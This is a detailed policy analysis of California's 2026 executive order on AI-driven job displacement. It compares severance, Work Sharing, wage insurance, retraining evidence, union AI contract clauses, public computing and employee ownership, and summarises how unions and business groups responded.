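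But severance would do little for the young workers in the Stanford payroll study. Someone laid off after 18 months would get one week's pay, and a graduate who was never hired would get nothing.

A severance requirement could also make companies more cautious about hiring. Edward Lazear found in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990) that countries with more generous severance tended to have lower employment, although those countries differ in many other ways. New Jersey's formula is less generous than many he studied. Companies might be more likely to use contractors or keep layoffs below 50 than to hire fewer people overall.

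Employers also object because they often pay severance voluntarily in return for a worker's promise not to sue. New Jersey's law entitles the worker to severance without that promise, so a company that wants the promise has to offer something extra.

Severance probably also gives people time to look for work, but that may not lead to better jobs. In *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007), David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber studied an Austrian rule that gave laid-off workers two months' pay if they had been with their employer for at least three years. They compared people laid off just before and just after reaching three years. Those who received severance found work at a rate 8% to 12% lower, and their new jobs paid no better. The payment still helped them cover their bills, but it is hard to defend as a way to improve job matches.

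### What other countries could offer LWDA's comparison

Newsom asked LWDA to compare policies in other countries "to the extent practicable." According to the National Law Review, this could lead to proposals for mandatory severance in California. Britain, Austria and Denmark would make a useful comparison because they handle the cost of losing a job in very different ways.

British employers must pay severance even if they lay off only one person. An employee with at least two years' service gets a week's pay for each full year worked between the ages of 22 and 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each year from 41. The law counts up to 20 years and caps the weekly pay used in the calculation, at £719 from April 2025. A company that replaced ten people with AI every month would owe severance to all those with two years' service, but in New Jersey it might owe them nothing.

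Austria replaced its severance rule for new jobs in 2003. Employers now pay 1.53% of each worker's wages into an individual account, which the worker keeps when changing jobs. Someone who loses a job can generally withdraw the money after three years of contributions. For a worker earning $1,600 a week, eight years of contributions would come to about $10,200 before investment returns.

The Austrian accounts better suit an economy where people change jobs often. Under them, companies also gain nothing by laying workers off shortly before they qualify. But employers pay the same amount whether or not they lay anyone off, so the accounts do not discourage layoffs. California could collect the contributions through payroll, though workers would need years to build up useful balances.

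Denmark relies more on unemployment benefits than on severance. Employers can dismiss people fairly easily, and members of voluntary unemployment funds can receive up to 90% of their previous earnings for as long as two years. Benefits are capped, so well-paid workers receive a much smaller share of their earnings. In return, recipients have to look for work and take part in training or other job programs. The system helps people regardless of their last employer or the size of the layoff, but California would need far more tax revenue to copy it.

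### Stock instead of cash

Newsom also asked LWDA to consider stock and other forms of equity as compensation for displaced workers. Companies that already give employees stock could do this most easily. The stock usually vests over several years, and laid-off employees lose whatever has not vested. A state rule could require companies to let some or all of the unvested stock vest when they replace an employee with AI. It could also give people longer to exercise their stock options, since many companies allow only 90 days after an employee leaves.

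A company could instead issue new shares as severance. If AI then made the company more profitable, the workers it replaced would benefit too. The company would save cash, and existing shareholders would bear the cost because each of their shares would be a smaller part of the business.

At a publicly traded company, $12,800 in shares is almost as good as cash if the worker can sell them immediately. If the worker must hold them for a year and the price falls 30%, they will be worth $8,960. Someone who has just lost a salary is in a poor position to take that risk.

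Shares in a private company could be worth much less, because the worker may have no way to sell them and investors often have the right to be paid first if the company is sold for a low price. Options have no immediate value if the share price is below the price at which the worker can buy. Employees of nonprofits and public agencies could not receive stock.

Equity would also do little for many people in the jobs AI is most likely to affect. Suppose a bank replaces an outside call center with an AI system. The bank gets the savings, while the call center's employees get shares in a business that has just lost its main customer. Even when a company replaces its own staff, competition may force it to pass the savings on to customers, or the AI developer may collect them in fees.

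Dechert expected the order's provisions on employee ownership to encourage workers to ask for profit-sharing or equity. Workers with scarce skills may get them by negotiating. A state mandate would matter more to workers with little bargaining power, but they are the least likely to work for companies whose stock is easy to value and sell.

### Work Sharing

California's Work Sharing program was the first of its kind in the country, according to an archived EDD page. When a company cuts hours instead of jobs, EDD pays each worker a percentage of their normal unemployment benefit equal to the percentage cut in their hours and wages.

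The California EDD's *Work Sharing Program Toolkit* (2023) describes a company with 25 employees that needs 200 fewer hours of work a week. It could lay off five people or give all 25 a four-day week. If everyone qualifies for the maximum benefit of $450 a week, EDD pays $2,250 a week in either case, as five full benefits or 25 payments of $90.

The company must cut hours and wages by 10% to 60%. At least two employees must take part, and they must make up at least 10% of the workforce or of a department. The company must tell them in advance and maintain their health and retirement benefits, unless it makes the same changes for staff outside the program. If the workers have a union, it must agree and sign the application. According to EDD, seasonal, temporary and leased workers cannot take part, and neither can corporate officers or major stockholders with an investment in the company.

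Employees also need enough past wages to qualify for regular unemployment insurance and must have completed a normal work week before joining the program, according to the California EDD's *Work Sharing Information for Employees FAQs*. They have to accept any work their employer offers. If their hours temporarily fall by more than 60%, they can still receive benefits for up to three weeks in a row, according to Public Counsel's *Alert on EDD Work Sharing Program* (2025).

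An employer applies for a Work Sharing plan online or by mail, listing the participants' names and Social Security numbers, identifying the departments affected and estimating how many layoffs the plan will prevent. The plan begins on a Sunday and lasts a year, and the employer can apply for another. During the plan, the employer must keep giving participants the forms they need to claim benefits. Participants receive no benefits for the first week, as in regular unemployment insurance, according to the California EDD's *Work Sharing Information for Employers FAQs*.

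In the order's preamble, Newsom called the state's programs that offer alternatives to layoffs, such as Work Sharing, "underutilized." He gave no figures for how many employers use Work Sharing or how many could.

Some employers probably do not know about the program, and outreach can help. For *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Short-Time Compensation Program in Iowa and Oregon* (2017), Susan Houseman and colleagues sent information about similar programs in those states to some employers and not others. They found that the outreach increased both awareness and use, which supports the workplan that Newsom ordered under item 3b.

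Other reasons are harder to fix with advertising. A company that keeps 25 people on four days a week pays for 25 health plans, while one that lays off five pays for 20. The company also has paperwork to do all year. The $450 maximum makes the program less attractive to well-paid workers. If someone earning $800 a week loses a fifth of their hours, Work Sharing replaces about half of the lost pay. For someone earning $1,600, it replaces only 28%.

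The federal government paid the full cost of Work Sharing benefits until September 4, 2021, according to Lake County News' *EDD strengthens Work Sharing program*. Till von Wachter, who later worked on the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, argued at the time that the program kept more people on payrolls and helped companies rehire laid-off workers. His argument is strong when customers are likely to return after a pandemic.

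It is weaker when AI has permanently reduced the amount of work. EDD's rules prohibit employers from using the program as a transition to a layoff. For example, the employer of the 100 support agents whose AI assistant lets them handle twice as many calls could propose cutting everyone's hours in half, which is within the limits. But the company's services have not shrunk, and if it never expects to need those hours again, the plan would only postpone the layoffs.

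Research from Italy supports this distinction. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais, 2023) found that a similar program saved many jobs while companies were receiving support, but the effect disappeared when it ended. The program also kept some workers in struggling companies when better companies could have hired them.

LWDA could recommend allowing Work Sharing for a limited period while employees retrain. A call center worker might answer calls three days a week and spend the other two training for another job at the company. Federal law already permits participants to take approved training. The state would have to verify that the other job existed, or the program would subsidize the last months of jobs the company had already decided to eliminate.

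### One worker's income

Suppose a worker has earned $1,600 a week, or $83,200 a year, for eight full years. The table shows what the worker would receive before taxes under each set of rules. The New Jersey rows include only severance and assume the layoff is large enough to qualify.

| | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| California unemployment insurance | $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, after an unpaid first week | Up to $11,700 |
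| New Jersey severance, with 90 days' notice | Eight weeks' pay | $12,800 |
| New Jersey severance, with less notice | Twelve weeks' pay | $19,200 |
| California Work Sharing, with a 20% cut | $1,280 in wages and $90 in benefits a week | $71,150 over a year, with the first week of benefits unpaid |

With Work Sharing, the worker keeps 86% of their normal income and any health insurance. If the company does not recover, they could still lose the job when the plan ends.

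Unemployment insurance would replace 28% of the worker's pay. If California added New Jersey's severance without reducing unemployment benefits, the two would provide up to $24,500, or about 59% of what the worker would have earned in six months. A colleague with the same salary but only one year of service would get $13,300, including $1,600 in severance.

None of these payments helps if the next job pays much less. Wage insurance would make up part of the difference. If the worker found a job at $1,100 a week, a program that covered half the loss would pay $250 a week. The federal government ran a similar program for people aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign trade and whose new jobs paid less than $50,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more over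 the following years.

That makes wage insurance one of the more promising options for people whose skills have lost value. The state could limit the cost by capping payments at $10,000 over two years, as the federal program did. But Californians who lose jobs to AI may be younger and better paid than the workers in the study, so wage insurance might affect them differently.

### Subsidized jobs

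The order mentions "temporary subsidized employment programs like CalWORKs/JobsNOW." CalWORKs provides cash aid and job services to low-income families with children, and JobsNOW is a San Francisco program that subsidizes wages. In programs like these, a public agency pays some or all of a person's wages for a few months. The employer gets inexpensive help, and the worker gets a paycheck, recent experience and a chance at a permanent job.

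Many people laid off from office jobs would not qualify for CalWORKs because they have no children at home, or have too much income or savings. LWDA could recommend opening subsidized jobs to anyone who has been out of work for six months. The state could also offer these jobs to recent graduates, who might benefit more because employers seem to be hiring fewer of them.

Danielle Cummings and Dan Bloom reviewed evaluations of 13 subsidized employment programs, including ones in San Francisco and Los Angeles, in *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* (2020). Most programs increased employment while participants held the subsidized jobs, but only some had lasting effects. The participants generally faced greater barriers to work than a laid-off accountant would. An accountant might move more easily from a subsidized job into a permanent one, but would also be more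 likely to find a permanent job without the subsidy.

If the state paid half the wages for a full-time job at $25 an hour for 26 weeks, it would spend $13,000 per person. If half the employers would have hired someone anyway, each additional job would cost $26,000. The $668 million that California will spend on interest on its unemployment debt this fiscal year could subsidize about 51,000 people at $13,000 each.

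### Service programs

Newsom told LWDA to help the long-term unemployed by promoting volunteer and service openings and exploring whether to expand the California Service Corps and Corps to Careers. The Service Corps includes several programs that pay people modestly for work such as tutoring, distributing food or preparing communities for wildfires. One of them, College Corps, gives undergraduates up to $10,000 for 450 hours of service during the school year.

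A service job could help someone fill a gap in their résumé or try a different field, especially if it led to public jobs that had openings. A former customer service agent might work in a school office and then apply for a permanent job there. But $10,000 would not support a family, and much of the Service Corps is for students and young people. Older workers would need higher pay and jobs that used their experience.

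Full-time service could conflict with unemployment benefits, because people who claim them must remain available for paid work. This would be less of a problem for people who had used up their 26 weeks of benefits. For others, EDD could explain how many hours of service they could do and how payments for that service would affect their benefits.

The state should also be careful not to let Service Corps members replace regular employees, as would happen if a school district laid off office staff and filled the gap with low-paid members. Funding is also at risk, because part of the Service Corps depends on grants from AmeriCorps, the federal service agency, and the Trump administration tried to cut those grants in 2025.

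### Workforce Pell Grants

Item 3d names only one training program, the Workforce Pell Grant. Pell Grants are federal grants that college students with low incomes do not have to repay. Since July 2026, the workforce version has covered job training that lasts 8 to 14 weeks, with 150 to 599 hours of instruction. This could suit someone who cannot afford to spend two years in college after losing a job.

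A state's governor must first approve a program as preparation for well-paid or in-demand work, and the federal government then checks its results. At least 70% of students must complete it, and at least 70% of those who do must find jobs. The school must also have offered the program for at least a year. These rules should keep out many poor courses, but they would also prevent a college from using the grants for a new course designed in response to a sudden wave of AI layoffs.

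The application form could exclude people who need the money. It normally uses income from two years earlier, so the worker who earned $83,200 might appear too well off despite having no salary now. College financial aid offices can adjust for a job loss, but the worker has to know to ask. EDD could include instructions for requesting this adjustment with every unemployment claim, and local workforce boards could help people prepare the request during their notice period.

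The federal Education Department tested Pell Grants for very short programs before Congress created the new version. *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs* (2020) reports that offering them raised enrollment by about 15 percentage points and completion by about 9. The study did not measure participants' later earnings, which matter more to someone leaving an occupation that AI is shrinking.

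People also need an income while they train. Through California Training Benefits, EDD can let claimants collect unemployment benefits during approved training without looking for work. LWDA could recommend automatically approving Workforce Pell courses for the program. The worker in the example would still have to live on $450 a week, but a 12-week course would leave about three months of benefits for the job search.

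## Reviewing union contracts, training and ways to share AI's gains

LWDA had until October 15, 2026, to review how union contracts deal with AI (item 4) and whether the state's training programs suit a changing job market (item 5). GovOps had to give the Governor its ideas for steering AI toward the public good (item 9) by the same day. As of early December, a limited search had found none of this work. GovOps did endorse one of the options in item 9, a public computing center, in its November report on AI safety.

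In items 4 and 5, Newsom told LWDA to "review" contracts and training but did not require a report, so LWDA could have complied without publishing anything.

### AI clauses in union contracts

A notice clause requires an employer to tell the union before introducing new technology. A consultation clause also requires the employer to discuss or bargain over the effects, though the employer can usually go ahead if the talks fail. A consent clause gives a right to refuse. For example, the screenwriters' 2023 contract bars studios from making writers use ChatGPT. Other clauses allow the technology but provide for retraining, transfers, severance or payment for the use of a worker's voice or image.

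Four recent agreements combine these protections in different ways:

| Workers and employers | Main terms on AI or automation |
|---|---|
| Film and television actors; Hollywood studios (2023) | A studio needs an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica. If the replica performs scenes the actor would have performed in person, the actor gets paid for the days the work would have taken. |
| Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas; MGM, Caesars and Wynn (2023) | Advance notice of technology that affects jobs, and training to use it. Workers whose jobs it eliminates get $2,000 in severance per year of service or can try for another job at the company. |
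| Journalists; Politico (2024) | 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before Politico introduces AI that would substantially change their duties. |
| Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts; port employers (2025) | No fully automated equipment, and additional jobs when terminals add certain semi-automated cranes. |

A union contract can require notice much earlier than Cal-WARN does. Suppose the Fresno company runs its AI system alongside its support agents for six months before laying off 60 of them. Cal-WARN would give the agents two months' warning, but a union with a clause like Politico's would learn of the system about eight months before the layoffs, when the company could still change its plans.

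Politico's journalists have already enforced their clause. In 2024 Politico published AI-generated summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and it gave paying subscribers a tool that wrote reports from its journalism. In November 2025, 15 months after the convention, an arbitrator ruled that both projects had breached the contract.

It is much harder to tell how many jobs any of these clauses has saved. Studios made fewer films and shows after 2023 for reasons largely unrelated to AI, so actors' employment figures would not show the effect of the consent clause.

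An older California agreement shows how a union can accept machinery in exchange for a share of the savings. In 1960, West Coast port employers agreed to pay $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. In return, they could bring in machines and use smaller work crews. The deal benefited registered dockworkers but did little for younger people whom the ports would otherwise have hired later. A contract about AI could easily leave out future workers in the same way.

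Employers worry that such clauses cause delays. Volberding and Kamran, lawyers who advise public agencies, ask in *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* whether more process would protect workers or delay tools that could help them and the public. There is some evidence that consultation does not stop automation. In *Robots and Worker Voice* (2021), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that, among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. This is only a correlation, and successful companies may be more likely to have both representatives and robots.

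### Workplaces without a union

Only about one in seven California employees belonged to a union in 2024. Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* suggests that LWDA's review could identify contract terms for the state to extend by law to non-union employees. Littler also thought the order's emphasis on "worker voice" could influence legislation affecting non-union employers.

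Federal law governs collective bargaining in the private sector (Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *Transportation network company drivers*, 2025), so California almost certainly cannot order most private employers to bargain over AI. It has more freedom with public employees and with groups that the federal law leaves out, such as farmworkers and rideshare drivers.

California can, however, set minimum standards for all employers. In *Fort Halifax*, the US Supreme Court also rejected the argument that federal labor law overrode Maine's severance law. On the same basis, a state law could probably require notice of new AI systems, or retraining for the people those systems replace.

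But notice of an AI system is less useful to workers without a union. A union can respond by asking for changes, threatening a strike or going to arbitration, while a non-union worker can mainly start looking for another job. An employer may also hesitate to set up a staff committee on AI, because federal law bars employers from dominating or supporting an organization that deals with them over working conditions.

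Consent is even harder to transfer. A studio that copies an actor's face needs that actor, but a company that trains an AI system on recordings of 100 support agents may not need any one agent's calls, so each agent's refusal would have little effect. The terms in the table also reflect unusual bargaining power, since actors had stopped production for months and dockworkers had shut down ports for three days.

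Legislators have already imposed some limits that unions might otherwise have had to negotiate contract by contract. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) lists new laws that require human oversight when managers use AI to discipline or fire people and that prevent California State University from replacing faculty with AI.

In its announcement, the Governor's office described item 4 as a search for ways that bargaining "has delivered positive outcomes for workers." A useful review would also cover bad outcomes. LWDA would need to know what unions gave up to get their AI clauses and which demands they dropped. It would also have to follow employers for several years and compare them with similar employers that have no union. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's searchable inventory of technology clauses would be a good place to start, but the text of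 a clause doesn't show whether anyone has used it.

### Judging training programs

In item 5, Newsom asked whether training programs were "fit for purpose" and aimed at growing industries and professions. A program can meet the first test but fail the second if it teaches people well for an occupation that is about to shrink.

Suppose 100 people take a $6,000 course in medical billing and 70 of them find jobs. If 60 would have found similar jobs anyway, the course led to only 10 additional jobs, at a cost of $60,000 each. Job-placement rates, including the 70% standard for Workforce Pell Grants, do not show how many jobs are additional. LWDA could estimate that number from EDD's wage records by comparing trainees with similar unemployed people who did not take the course.

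Current growth is also a poor guide to which occupations will last. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *California's AI Workforce Advantage* argues that the state should plan around tasks and skills, because a strategy based on job counts by occupation will miss changes in the work itself. It puts California's workforce investment at nearly $1 billion a year, so redirecting even a small share could matter.

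The group represents employers, who want the state to pay for the skills they need, but its argument is sound. If AI takes over coding insurance claims while people still handle disputes, a medical billing course should spend more time on disputes. But the available measures are too crude for colleges to make such decisions automatically. The unemployment tracker's scores sometimes combine very different jobs, such as bookkeepers and stock clerks, so a college should also talk to local employers before closing a course.

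### What retraining has achieved

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017) reports on the largest US experiment on the subject, which randomly divided about 36,000 people in 28 local areas into three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from staff, and the third could get funding for training as well. Over 30 months, the one-on-one help raised earnings, but access to training funds did not raise them further. Many people who were not eligible for the funds trained anyway with other money, so the experiment did not compare training with no training.

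Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, reached opposite conclusions. A 2012 evaluation matched participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants earned about $3,300 a year less four years later. Benjamin Hyman, a coauthor of the wage-insurance study, used differences in how often federal investigators approved applications to measure the program's effect. His paper *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) estimated that approval raised workers' total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the annual gains had disappeared by the end.

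Hyman's method is more convincing because which investigator handles a case has little to do with a worker's prospects, while people who sign up for training may already have worse prospects than those who don't. However, the program also extended unemployment benefits, so training may not account for all of the gains.

How much a course raises earnings depends heavily on its subject. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 2005) followed displaced workers at community colleges in Washington State. A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. For technical, math and science courses, the gains were 14% for men and 29% for women, compared with 4% and 3% for other courses. The workers had lost their jobs in the 1990s, and AI may now have some of the technical skills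 that raised earnings then.

Programs that train people for specific jobs with local employers raised earnings by 12% to 34% in randomized trials, according to *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) by Lawrence Katz and colleagues. The programs screened applicants and mostly served low-wage workers, so a laid-off programmer might gain less.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman and colleagues, is the most relevant study for LWDA. It covers 1.6 million periods of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023 and compares trainees with similar people who received only help looking for work. Training raised earnings for people from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by 25% less than for people from less exposed ones. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Most of the data predate ChatGPT,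 but they suggest that a course about AI is not necessarily the best choice for someone who lost a job to it.

### EDD's AI playbook

Newsom asked EDD for a playbook for helping workers displaced from AI-exposed occupations. He also told EDD to show local workforce boards how to use money from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job-training law, to teach AI literacy.

EDD is paying the California Workforce Association, entirely with federal money, to develop an AI workforce strategy that will probably become the playbook, or a large part of it. The association's *Blueprint Design Team · Charter* describes this "AI Workforce Blueprint" as "anchored in" N-6-26. According to EDD's *California Invests in the Future by Preparing Workers and Employers*, the strategy should help boards build expertise, follow AI trends and coordinate with one another.

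If the Blueprint is the playbook, it will be late. According to the California Workforce Association's *California Workforce AI Strategy*, the association scheduled the first design meeting for August 12, and the three local boards helping to write the Blueprint were committing to about 12 months of work. EDD could have issued a shorter version by October 15, but there is no sign that it did.

Each of the three boards gets $50,000 and will help run two community meetings with local workers and employers, one to gather ideas and one to test the draft. The application form describes the ideal project leader as "optimistic about AI for workers." An optimist may be better at persuading other boards to use the Blueprint, which is supposed to help people whose occupations AI threatens. But a skeptic might be quicker to notice that a recommended course leads to another threatened job.

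For each exposed occupation, a good playbook would list less exposed jobs with similar pay, the skills workers already have for those jobs, and local courses with a record of raising earnings. A board could then give a 45-year-old insurance clerk three or four realistic options at the first appointment. Given the results of the federal experiment, that appointment may help the clerk as much as the course.

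The playbook could also encourage boards to act before a layoff. Boards can spend up to 20% of their federal money for adults and displaced workers on training current employees at companies at risk of layoffs, according to a California Workforce Association toolkit. A board with $5 million could use $1 million to help a call center retrain people for other jobs there. But if the company would have paid for the training anyway, the board would have less money for people who are already unemployed.

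AI literacy is the cheaper part of the assignment. In August 2025 the US Department of Labor encouraged states to spend federal training money on it, according to the Arizona Department of Economic Security's *Guidance for State and Local Workforce Development Systems on TEGL 03-25* (2025). The National Law Review adds that governors can use their reserve funds too. California already offers at least two courses:

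- In April EDD advertised a free federal course that teaches by text message for about 10 minutes a day over seven days (EDD's *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026)).
- In July LWDA launched AI-Ready California, a short credential that it developed with the state's public colleges, Amazon Web Services and the education software company Instructure (LWDA's *California launches first-in-nation AI literacy micro-credential program* (2026)).

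Seventy minutes of training by text message may help someone use a chatbot to write a cover letter, but it does not replace training for a new occupation. If boards report both as "AI training," legislators could think the state has retrained far more people than it has.

### Directing AI revenue to public uses

Item 9 starts from the idea that companies mostly build what customers will pay for. An AI system that finds contaminated wells in poor rural towns could do a lot of good without making a profit. Newsom asked GovOps how to encourage projects like this, and suggested "voluntary or mandatory programs" that would use part of AI companies' revenue.

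A voluntary program would be quick and would not need legislation. In the order's preamble, Newsom mentions agreements with NVIDIA, Adobe, Google, IBM and Microsoft to expand AI training at public colleges. But companies can choose projects that promote their own products, and they can stop when money is tight.

A mandatory program could raise much more. The AI industry's worldwide revenue is about $375 billion a year, according to the preamble's estimate. If a tenth of that came from customers in California, a 1% charge would raise $375 million. Companies that profit from publicly funded research would pay back some of the public's money, and the state would have steady funding for projects that the market neglects.

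The charge would be hard to pass and to define. A tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the Legislature. Companies could argue that a charge on AI services breaks federal law, which bars states from singling out online commerce for taxation. Legislators would also have to decide whether Google's advertising revenue counts as AI revenue because AI selects the ads. A tax on revenue would hit companies that are losing money, and companies with little competition could pass it on to their customers.

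The state could avoid most of these problems by funding the projects from general taxes, though they would then compete with schools and health care for money. It could also promise to buy a system that does not exist yet, as donors did in 2009 when they committed $1.5 billion to subsidize pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. California could offer to pay $20 million for a system for testing wells that met a published standard, and would owe nothing if nobody succeeded.

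None of these programs would necessarily help people who lose their jobs. Under item 9, the money would support "beneficial deployments of AI," which differs from paying for retraining or income support.

### Public computing power

Researchers who want to build or test AI need specialized chips, and a few companies control most of them. SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, already includes a plan for a public alternative called CalCompute. According to California Compute, an advocacy site, the law calls for a fully state-owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, but only if the Legislature funds it.

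StateScoop reported that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May, the same month Newsom issued the order. An independent group then organized the research consortium with the Government Operations Agency's approval. The agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists January 1, 2027, as the deadline for a CalCompute plan. The law requires the plan to cover existing computing resources, the cost of building and running CalCompute, and possible funding sources, according to a copy on Counsel Stack.

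In the November safety report, GovOps recommended establishing CalCompute so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, and funding it with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent safety verifiers. GovOps was also responsible for item 9, so its unpublished recommendations may well include something similar.

The surcharge makes sense because the companies whose models need testing would pay for the means to test them. But it might not raise much. If ten developers each paid verifiers $20 million a year, a 10% surcharge would bring in $20 million a year. At $3 an hour per chip, that would rent about 760 chips around the clock, while leading companies train models on more than 100,000. CalCompute could still be useful for safety tests, climate research or medical models, but at that size it could not compete with the largest companies.

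The state would also have to decide whether to own the chips. Ownership gives researchers more independence and could cost less than renting if they use the chips heavily. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, and an underused data center would waste money. Renting computing time from cloud companies would be more flexible, though it would leave public researchers dependent on some of the companies they want to examine.

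Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, told StateScoop that safety oversight was only a small part of what communities needed and that they wanted "some kind of sense of control" over AI. Access to computing power could give universities and nonprofits some of that, but it would do less for laid-off workers such as insurance clerks.

### Employee ownership

Item 10 would give workers a more direct share of the gains. Newsom told GO-Biz to evaluate employee ownership and, "where appropriate," support it.

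Most employee-owned companies in the US use an employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP. A trust buys shares for the employees, usually with a loan that the company repays from its profits. Suppose the owner of a 60-person company sells it to such a trust for $6 million. Once the company has repaid the loan, the employees' accounts will average $100,000 if the company's value has not changed. If AI then makes the company 20% more valuable, the average account gains $20,000. Employees usually do not pay for the shares, but they have little say in how managers run the company.

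Worker cooperatives are rarer. Each member has one vote, so members can decide whether to use AI to cut jobs, shorten the work week or take on more customers.

GO-Biz had to look for regulatory barriers and ideas from other states. One barrier is that licensed accountants must hold a majority of any California accounting firm, so the Los Angeles firm that stopped hiring graduates could not simply sell itself to all its staff. Cost is a more common problem. Setting up an ESOP can cost more than $100,000 in legal and valuation fees, and banks may be reluctant to lend to a group of employees with few assets. Colorado offers a tax credit for part of the cost of converting a company. California could adopt a similar credit, but it cannot change the federal pension rules that cause much of the expense.

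Employee-owned companies may also be slower to lay people off. In *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* (2017), Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse found that US public companies with employee ownership cut fewer jobs when business was bad. Well-managed companies may be more likely to share ownership, so ownership may not fully explain the difference.

The biggest disadvantage of employee ownership is that workers can lose their jobs and savings together. United Airlines employees accepted pay cuts in 1994 in return for 55% of the company, which went bankrupt in 2002. Someone who loses a job at a healthy ESOP company keeps the shares they have earned, but may have to wait several years for payouts to start.

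Employee ownership is also most practical when an owner wants to sell, often to retire. Such sales could keep many small California businesses going, but they would not give those businesses' workers a share in the companies that develop AI.

### Universal basic capital

Under universal basic capital, the government would give everyone, wherever they work, assets that can grow and produce income, such as shares in an investment fund, rather than the regular payments of a universal basic income.

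Newsom's announcement uses the phrase, but the order does not assign anyone to study the idea. The closest wording is in the preamble, which mentions "universal access to capital" through CalKIDS, the state's savings accounts for children. *Governor Issues Executive Order on AI and the Workforce*, from the California State Association of Counties, also describes the order as exploring changes to how workers "build wealth," which fits item 10 better than a program for everyone.

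CalKIDS, though small now, is an example of how such a program could begin. The state invests up to $1,500 per child, though most children get much less. At a 5% annual return, $1,500 would grow to about $3,600 in 18 years, which could pay for a short training course but would not replace a salary.

Alaska has a larger version, which invests part of the state's oil revenue in a fund and pays nearly every resident an annual dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but did increase part-time work (*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, 2022).

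The best argument for universal basic capital is that AI may shift income from people who work to people who own companies. If everyone owned shares in those companies, everyone would gain when profits rose. A fund could hold shares in many companies, so people would not have to guess which AI company would succeed or depend on how well their own employer did.

The main problem is cost. Paying each of California's 39 million residents $1,000 a year would cost $39 billion annually. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need about $975 billion to cover that. The 1% charge on AI revenue described above would provide less than $10 per person per year. Governments could also get shares directly from AI companies. *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered the federal government a stake in July.

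A fund could start small and grow for decades, but someone who loses a job in 2027 needs help sooner. The $375 million from the AI charge could instead give 37,500 displaced workers $10,000 each. That would be a much better use of the money if AI eliminates a moderate number of jobs. If AI eventually replaces most paid work, the state could no longer rely on targeted help for a small group, and a fund started early would be far more valuable.

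## How employers, unions and law firms responded

Most of the public reaction to N-6-26 came in May and June 2026. Unions were glad that Newsom had acted but wanted him to limit AI, not just study it. Law firms told employers that they had no new duties yet but should prepare for some. The main business groups do not appear to have commented, and nobody appears to have responded publicly to LWDA's November recommendations.

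### Unions

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, saw "a little sliver of hope" in the order, according to the Daily Journal's *Newsom AI order puts employers on notice* (2026). She liked its language on union contracts. She mainly objected that Newsom had assumed catastrophic job losses that the state could still prevent. She counted about 21 bills in the Legislature that would save jobs by keeping AI out of certain areas. In a statement quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026), she said it was "not enough to just study the issue."

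Her approach works best where the state employs the workers or licenses the work, as with university faculty and nurses. It is harder to apply to a bank's call center, because the bank can move the jobs to another state. Even with strict limits on AI, some people would lose their jobs and need the help that LWDA was told to review.

Gonzalez also opposed universal basic income. She asked who would pay for it when billionaires and large companies already resist taxes, and said there was "dignity in work." The order does not propose a basic income, but her question about funding applies equally to universal basic capital.

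SEIU Local 1000, which represents state employees, was more concerned with the state's own use of AI. In the union's *Statement on New AI Executive Order*, its president, Anica Walls, said state workers were already reporting AI tools that created extra work, made mistakes and needed a lot of supervision. She wanted "a real seat at the table" when agencies introduce them.

N-6-26 does little about that. Item 4 directs LWDA to consult unions about how collective bargaining deals with technology, but it gives state workers no say over the tools they use. Newsom could have offered them a say without waiting for LWDA, because his administration negotiates their contracts. The union also told its members that the order requires agencies to prepare support "like improved severance packages," but the order requires only a review of severance and any recommendations that follow from it.

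Gonzalez was much more positive by September 30, when Newsom signed several bills that her federation had sponsored. She said that workers and unions had "changed the national narrative" on AI, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions. She was responding to the new laws, not to anything the agencies had produced under the order.

### Business groups

Five web searches found no statement on the order from the California Chamber of Commerce, the National Federation of Independent Business (which represents small companies), or the technology industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. These groups may have commented in places the searches missed, or spoken to LWDA privately.

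The lobbying over SB 951 gives some idea of how businesses would respond to further changes to Cal-WARN. The Chamber objected to that bill's costs and penalties, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group doubted that employers could show that AI was the sole cause of a layoff. A group that opposed new notice requirements might still welcome other parts of the order, such as state-funded training.

Small-business groups had less reason to object. Under items 10 and 11, GO-Biz is supposed to help small companies adopt AI and look at ways to support employee ownership. Cal-WARN also generally does not cover companies with fewer than 75 employees, though that could change if LWDA recommended covering smaller workplaces.

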